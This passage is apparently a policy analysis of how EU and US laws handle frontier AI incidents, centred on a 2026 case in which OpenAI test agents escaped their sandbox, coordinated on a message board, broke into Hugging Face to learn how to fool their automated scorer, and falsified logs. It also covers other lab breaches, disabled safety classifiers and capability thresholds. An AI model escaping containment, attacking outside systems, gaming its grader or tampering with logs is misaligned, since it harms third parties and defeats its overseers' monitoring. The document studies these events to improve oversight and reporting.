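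Of the possible triggers for regulation, a model's capability is closest to what the law is meant to address. But capability can be tested only once the model exists, and the result depends on the tools and time that testers give the model. The developer usually runs the tests and may escape regulation if the score is low, so if capability were the only trigger, developers would have a reason not to test thoroughly.

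The EU's combination seems the best of the designs in force. A compute threshold covers most large models automatically, and the Commission can add an efficient model that falls below it. But the Commission has to know that the model exists, which is much less likely for one that a company keeps to itself than for a popular product. A spending trigger would help with these companies. California still has choices to make about which companies to cover, and Ziosi and co-authors list this among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages the risks for years.

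### Models that nobody has released

Stage 3 incidents have begun in tests that developers ran on their own models. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic models got into the systems of three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. Whether the AI Act covers such tests depends mostly on four passages:

- Article 2(6) excludes models that somebody develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
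- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions.
- Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but also that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in research and development before release.
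- Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may stem from its development, as well as from its release and use.

These passages are hard to reconcile. Article 2(6) is of little use to a company that develops models for sale, but Article 2(8) appears to exclude the activity whose risks Article 55 requires providers to manage. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* that lawyers and companies were already asking in April 2025 whether the Act applied during development. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) analyses the exceptions for scientific and product-oriented research, and argues that in many cases the Act doesn't account for how AI research is done.

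The break-ins of summer 2026 gave practical importance to the question of whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reports two views. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

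The Commission had taken a broader position in September, when it told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It also said OpenAI should have reported a May incident in which models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The two positions are compatible if the duties apply during testing but the Commission chooses not to enforce them until a model gets out. A developer would then have a legal duty to contain its models but little reason to fear a penalty before one got out.

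For a model that has never been on the market, Scannell seems to have the better reading. Article 2(8) is binding, and a recital can't override it. The article has no exception for tests that end up affecting the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the Act does cover tests in real-world conditions, but this probably doesn't help the Commission much. The Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, run outside the laboratory to gather data. An accidental break-in is hard to fit into that definition.

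Even the effect on the EU market is debatable. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, while Hardwareluxx reported that no other customer models, datasets or packages on Hugging Face were affected.

The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55, which KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* identifies as the source of the relevant duties. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in the EU, so they are providers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then ask whether a company with models on the market had properly assessed the risks of developing them. This argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale when it was tested,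 since Article 2(8) excludes only activity before release. It may also work for a model that goes on sale later, and is weakest for one that the company never sells.

Other experts are divided. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs but that its AI Office lacks resources and political backing.

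No court or regulator had settled the question by early December. The Commission had sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the questions cover security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, so the Commission is already asking about conditions inside the laboratory. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

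The outcome will matter to more than these two companies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. In Anthropic's case, a misconfiguration at its outside testing partner, Irregular, gave Claude real internet access. But a firm that only tests other companies' models is neither a provider under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models nor a frontier developer under SB 53, so any duty has to reach it through the developer that hired it.

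The EU's Code of Practice goes further into the development phase than the Commission official did. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to run lighter evaluations at set points during development, such as after a given amount of training compute. They also promise to guard against models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its systems. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, X has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has signed none of it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act's scope, so a signatory could break one of these promises during a test and still argue in court that the Act didn't apply.

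If the courts accept the official's view, the Act would become enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. This might be adequate for stage 3, because the prospect of a fine gives other developers a reason to improve their testing environments. At stage 4, the law would apply too late to help.

### Internal use under SB 53

SB 53 covers internal use much more clearly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and the dangers it lists include a model that evades its developer's control. A large developer's framework must describe how the company protects the weights (the stored parameters) of unreleased models and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. A developer reporting a critical safety incident must state whether internal use was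 involved.

The requirements are still fairly weak. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that late amendments had removed the internal-use assessments from what companies must publish. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, but these are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. There are good reasons to keep a company's security details secret, but outside researchers, who might notice a poor assessment, cannot see even the summaries.

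Reason Foundation worries that the regular summaries will become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. The summaries could also come too late. On the default three-month schedule, a company could finish a model, give it broad access to the company's systems and have an accident before the next summary was due. Requiring companies to file when a model first goes into extensive internal use would address both problems better than a fixed schedule.

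The revenue trigger leaves a larger gap. Only large developers have to produce the framework and the summaries, while other frontier developers owe just the basic report, which is due when they release a model. A well-funded company with little revenue could therefore train a model above 10^26 FLOP and use it for its own research for a year without explaining to California how it keeps the model under control. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but only after something had gone wrong. Legislators could close this gap by applying the internal-use duties to every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. Few companies can afford a training run of that size, so the change would add paperwork for hardly any small firms.

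## How authorities learn that something has gone wrong

For an official to learn of an AI incident, somebody usually has to notice it, decide that it fits a legal definition and report it before a deadline. The office that receives the report then has to understand it and pass it to someone who can act. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested all these steps. It is the best documented stage 3 incident so far, because both companies and a team of outside researchers published accounts of it.

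### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes, which were supposed to keep them off the open internet and apart from each other.

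The warning signs began two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in unrelated training runs started in May to leave notes for each other in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both activities at about that time. On 26 June agents taking the cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

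Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked the store out of service. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter settings. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The company concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why this mattered.

The rest took two weeks:

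- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- **10 July:** An agent found Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and shared them with the others.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents used the credentials, together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on its servers, collect more credentials and copy private source code.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face told the public that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose system it was.
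- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** An alert about unusual activity in its own systems led OpenAI to start shutting down the test.
- **20 July:** OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face, concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face so.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

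Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses language models to sort real threats from routine noise. OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble on its own side but did not connect them with an attack on anyone else until a week after the attack ended. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

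European Commission officials told reporters at the end of July that OpenAI had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express. If so, the Commission knew within about a day of OpenAI making the connection.

Sources differ on how long the attack lasted. Hugging Face first wrote that the intruder had moved through its systems "over a weekend", but later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, a correction noted in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's servers to 11 to 13 July, and the listed events there span about 44 hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the agents were on the open internet for "several days". These figures probably measure different things. The agents were online from 8 July, so the episode outside OpenAI's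 network lasted at least five days, including about two inside Hugging Face's servers.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three researchers examine the agents' records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Once it was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined it. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

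The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken in to get the solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. However, many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents expected an automated scorer to read their logs and disqualify any answer they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also falsified parts of their own logs.

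Neither the victim nor the public could have found this out without OpenAI's cooperation, which was limited. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their account, although they reported no important redactions that they could not describe. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. A central question for a regulator is why the alert of 27 June did not stop the test, and only OpenAI has published an answer.

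### Whether California's definition covers it

SB 53 obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident", and the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives four categories. Here is how the break-in fares under each:

1. *Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.* Nobody has reported an injury, so this category does not apply, whatever the agents copied.
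2. *Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.* The conduct fits well, since the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. The scale does not fit, because the known harm is far below the threshold of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars.
3. *Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.* The statute doesn't define loss of control. Even if the break-in counts as one, it again lacks an injury.
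4. *A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.* This needs no injury, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category leaves room for argument. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found each of its elements uncertain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

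The investigators' report in August strengthened the case for deception. At least 20% of the agents in their sample showed clear interest in tampering with their logs, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions, all on a small scale. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. OpenAI also uses the logs to see what its agents have done, so an agent that falsifies them weakens the company's monitoring whatever its aim. This holds even if, as a lawyer for OpenAI could argue, the scorer itself is neither a control nor monitoring.

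The exclusion for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI much, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking skill, not to get a model to forge logs or attack a real company.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered the incident too remote from the mass harm in the statute, because it caused little financial damage and no injuries. One could also reasonably argue that the incident meets the requirement. OpenAI itself called it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and "a critical shift in the security landscape". If hundreds of agents can coordinate a break-in that their developer does not notice, one that causes a billion dollars in damage seems more likely than before. But the statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase, so a developer that would rather not report can defend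 that choice.

The state took the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the evidence of falsified logs came out. In September the office still maintained that SB 53 isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is fair in general but fits this incident poorly, because the legislature's own findings seem to describe it, listing AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that justified the law.

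The underlying problem is that most of the definition depends on harm. Arnold and Llerena point out that a government will hear about a mass casualty event anyway, so a duty to report it adds little. They also object that, under the deception category, a company has to know whether an incident shows increased risk before it must report it, though the report is supposed to supply the information needed to judge that.

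### Other definitions, other deadlines

New York's RAISE Act would have produced the same result, because it uses the same definition as California's law and Illinois's SB 315. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which covers the final version that the governor signed in March 2026. In the December 2025 version, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. New York and California both shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's deadlines do not apply yet.

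The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary Code of Practice turns this into deadlines, which run from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

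| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company that has signed the Code must also update the authorities at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The Hugging Face break-in fits the category of cyberattacks, so there is no need to argue about whether it involved injuries or deception. OpenAI, one of the signatories, told the Commission well within five days of discovering its role. It is still unclear whether the Act covers models under test, but the EU's definition fit this incident and California's did not.

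A proposed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, with four co-sponsors from both parties. It also has four categories of critical safety incident, but three require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer to subvert its controls, and loss of control. Agents that break out of a sandbox and attack a stranger's servers would count as a loss of control on almost any ordinary reading. But the bill does not define the term, so a company could still argue that it never lost control of agents it was able to switch off. Congress could easily settle the question by adding a definition.

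The bill would require every developer above 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue, to report incidents within 72 hours. An earlier discussion draft allowed 15 days. The bill would also override the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois, so a weak final version could leave the country with weaker reporting rules than those states have now.

To see how much the deadline matters, suppose that each of OpenAI's internal discoveries had been reportable. The reports would have been due on these dates:

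| What OpenAI knew | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: an agent had reached the internet without permission | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: agents in a cyber test were using the software store to communicate | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents had taken control of the store | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

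The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A rule that required reports only of the attack itself would have been too late, however short the deadline. If the rule had also covered the unauthorised internet access in May, even California's 15-day deadline would have been early enough. The length of the deadline would have mattered for the discovery of 5 July, since a report within five days would have arrived just before the attack and one within 15 days a week after it ended. Which events must be reported therefore seems more important than the choice between 72 hours and 15 days, which legislators have argued about a good deal.

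### The other incidents

The Hugging Face case became public quickly because the victim was a technology company with its own detection system and a habit of publishing. Other cases took longer to become public.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event and between ten and 40 days after discovering it. A 72-hour rule that covered the event would have produced a report in August. The US state laws would have covered it only if it had caused an injury or met the strict test for deception, and they would not have sent the report to Australia. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments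 or require a developer to warn the victim.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins that occurred during its own cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that the tests went back to April and that one model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The Commission learned of the break-ins before the public did, as in OpenAI's case.

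Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that none of these cases triggered SB 53. EU commissioner Virkkunen says Google DeepMind has had incidents too. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and the public learned of it from journalists about four months later.

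This list contains the incidents that companies chose to announce, victims noticed or reporters uncovered, so it can't be treated as a full count. A company that monitors its agents poorly would have less to disclose and might look safer than one that investigates thoroughly.

### What happens to a report

California has a portal, linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

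The reports SB 53 requires can be very thin. The form has to ask only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know to judge the Hugging Face case: how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how and how quickly the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what it planned to change before restarting. The form would capture hardly any of this. The two want agencies to have the power to investigate and to set the contents of reports by regulation. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness as SB 53, since it requires few details, gives officials no power to demand documents and provides no money for the new Commerce Department office that would receive the reports.

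Outsiders will see very little of what California receives. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions for the legislature and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. Some secrecy is justified, as with the internal-use summaries, because a report may describe a weakness that others could still exploit. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, the annual summary must also omit such material.

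The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the office kept to its narrow reading all year, the summary may contain few incidents or none, even though agents from at least three companies got into other organisations' systems that year.

In New York, reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, that office may also accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own. Its annual reports begin in 2028, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A financial regulator at least has long experience of examining reluctant companies, but neither state has shown that it has the staff to tell a serious AI incident from a trivial one.

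### Whistleblowers

Employees can report some problems that authorities would otherwise miss. Several people at OpenAI knew about the unauthorised internet access weeks before the attack, and any of them could in principle have told an official.

SB 53 protects some employees who report problems. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, and an employee who wins a lawsuit over retaliation can recover attorney's fees.

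If an engineer who maintained OpenAI's training systems had seen the agents' notes in May, she might not have been protected for reporting them. The protection covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing risk, according to CalMatters, and her job might not count. One of the notes asked other agents for a missing data file, which would not have given her reasonable cause to expect 50 deaths. And if no reportable incident had occurred, the company's silence did not break the reporting rules. California's general whistleblower law might still have protected her, but only if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking some other law.

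The act's official summary also doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the incident portal, among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee who reports there may have to rely on the general law. Journalists aren't on the list either. The act also doesn't clearly protect people who work for other employers, such as staff at an outside testing firm, even though Anthropic's incidents arose at one.

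The FRONTIER Act would give employees less protection than SB 53 does. It would let members of the public report incidents to the Commerce Department, but it contains no protection against retaliation. The discussion draft it was based on included that protection, so it would be easy to restore. EU law covers more kinds of workers, because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors. But Article 87 applies to reports of breaches of the Act, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested.

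Whistleblower rules work best when an employee knows about a serious danger and the company is hiding it. They cannot help when employees do not realise they have something to report. This was part of the trouble in the summer of 2026, when people at OpenAI saw pieces of the problem without recognising how serious it was.

### Should near misses count?

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous abilities or expose a security failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. Aviation has worked this way for decades. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A separate board investigates crashes and can compel evidence.

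The argument for near-miss reporting gets stronger as the possible harm gets worse. Ordinary misuse gives authorities plenty of failures to learn from, but nobody could learn from an irreversible loss of control, so the only failures they can learn from in that case are smaller ones. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, described the Hugging Face attack on the blog Planned Obsolescence as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal judgement and may be too gloomy, but authorities would be unwise to assume it is wrong and wait for injuries.

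The main objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. Cheating is common when models take difficult tests, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiment alone. Forlini quotes METR as saying that it received about 1,300 transcripts. If 20% of those transcripts showed an agent interested in tampering with its logs, a rule that covered every such sign would have produced around 260 reports from this small sample. An office with a handful of staff would soon stop reading them carefully and might miss the one that mattered.

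Mandatory reporting could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a developer that searches its logs would find more to report, attract more attention and perhaps face more lawsuits. Worse, a developer might train its models against whatever behaviour the monitoring detects, which could teach them to avoid detection rather than to behave well. In either case, the number of reports would fall, and officials might mistake this for progress.

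These objections apply more to a badly designed rule than to near-miss reporting itself. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise minor events in periodic reports, and send a short notice first when a full report would interfere with containing the problem. The requirement to report quickly should depend on facts that a company can check without debating what a model intended. For example, developers could have 72 hours to report whenever an agent gets into an outside system without permission or takes control of the equipment meant to contain it. That rule would have covered the discovery of 5 July, the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare case, while hundreds of attempts to cheat on a test could have waited for a quarterly summary. Prompt reporting could also reduce any penalty, as it does for pilots, so that companies keep looking for problems.

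The capacity problem is harder to solve by drafting rules. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry into why agents misbehaved could take weeks or months. It would need people with deep access to the company's records. The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cyber incidents, but it had no statutory basis or power to compel evidence, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of an inquiry. An AI equivalent would need a statutory basis, the power to compel evidence, and engineers who understand how developers train models.

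Even a well-staffed investigator would start from the developer's logs. In July the falsified entries were few, and the researchers knew what to look for because the agents wrote openly about making them. A more capable system that concealed its actions and reasoning might leave the developer nothing to discover, in which case no reporting deadline would start.

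## Who measures the danger

Authorities receive an incident report after an AI system has gone wrong. Acting sooner requires someone to judge what a model could do before it does it. Frontier developers do this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. They test each new model, decide whether it has reached a threshold, and add the safeguards if it has. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe these thresholds in their safety frameworks, but each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, and decides whether a model has reached them.

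Ziosi and co-authors call this approach "trust but verify". Companies have much of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, which government bodies are supposed to check. So far California has relied mostly on trust. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* points out that SB 53 requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have done both.

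### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They are aimed at harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

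- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal

OpenAI's staff run automated tests first and bring in experts if the results are unclear. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who can accept or reject it and are overseen by a board committee. Outsiders test a model's dangerous abilities only if OpenAI thinks the model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

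In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it was still developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model had reached that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

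One point in favour of letting companies assess themselves is that OpenAI gave its own flagship model the most severe label it has, despite the drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the extra safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A government office with less access to the model would probably have taken longer to reach the same conclusion.

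The weak point is the last step, in which OpenAI judges its own safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It held back parts of Astra's training during August, then decided that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, and announced both on the same day. According to one published figure, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance. About one in 12 therefore got past the model itself, and OpenAI relied on other filters and monitoring to stop them. Whether that is safe enough depends partly on how much risk the public should bear, which OpenAI's leaders decided for the public.

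### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons for people with only basic training, and CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past ones. Anthropic has used CB-1-type safeguards since May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached an earlier version of that threshold. These safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests.

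In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in these safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the biological classifiers had been off for exchanges between the company's models and contractors. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), and Anthropic then raised its earlier risk rating for known weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but its February rating had assumed that a safeguard was on when it was partly off, and no outside inspector could have found out.

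Anthropic has judged every model so far to be below CB-2, including Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific tasks, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have put it above that level.

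The CB-2 threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that it used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams backed by experts. A model now has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks more like a higher bar. A threshold that a company can reword as its models approach it doesn't bind the company as a law would.

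A threshold with a number in it turned out to be no easier to apply. Under the policy, Anthropic's AI research threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's progress enough to fit two years of it into one. By then, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. This bears on stage 4, because faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps to build the next. In 2026 the company and its reviewers gave several answers to whether it had been reached:

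- **August:** Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up below two. The private version conceded that it was plausibly above two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.
- **5 November:** After 11 weeks of research inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold.
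- **November, with Mythos 5.2:** Anthropic estimated the pace of progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. It concluded that its use of the model did not speed up its research by a factor of two.
- **The next day:** In an update to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold.

The last two answers are compatible, because the policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects such a speed-up, and the prospectus relied on what the company expects from future models. Still, someone who read only the safety document would have got the wrong idea. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may have encouraged Anthropic to be frank there.

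Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Whoever chooses the method can therefore largely determine the estimate.

### What happens when a safeguard isn't ready

A threshold is useful only if crossing it has consequences. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped that promise in February 2026, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. It also argued that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

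In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that many people had relied on the old promise when they made important decisions. Anthropic's argument about competitors may well be right. If so, it supports binding every developer by law, since a company that keeps its promise only while it is comfortably ahead will probably break it when the race is closest.

SB 53 turns some promises into legal duties, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes under the act. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has already failed to do so. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the allegation concerns a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four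 kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give each a tier from one to three. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

OpenAI replied that it is "confident" in its compliance. It published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and says the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control. If the allegation is right, OpenAI left out the assessment that matters most for stages 3 and 4. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can bring a case.

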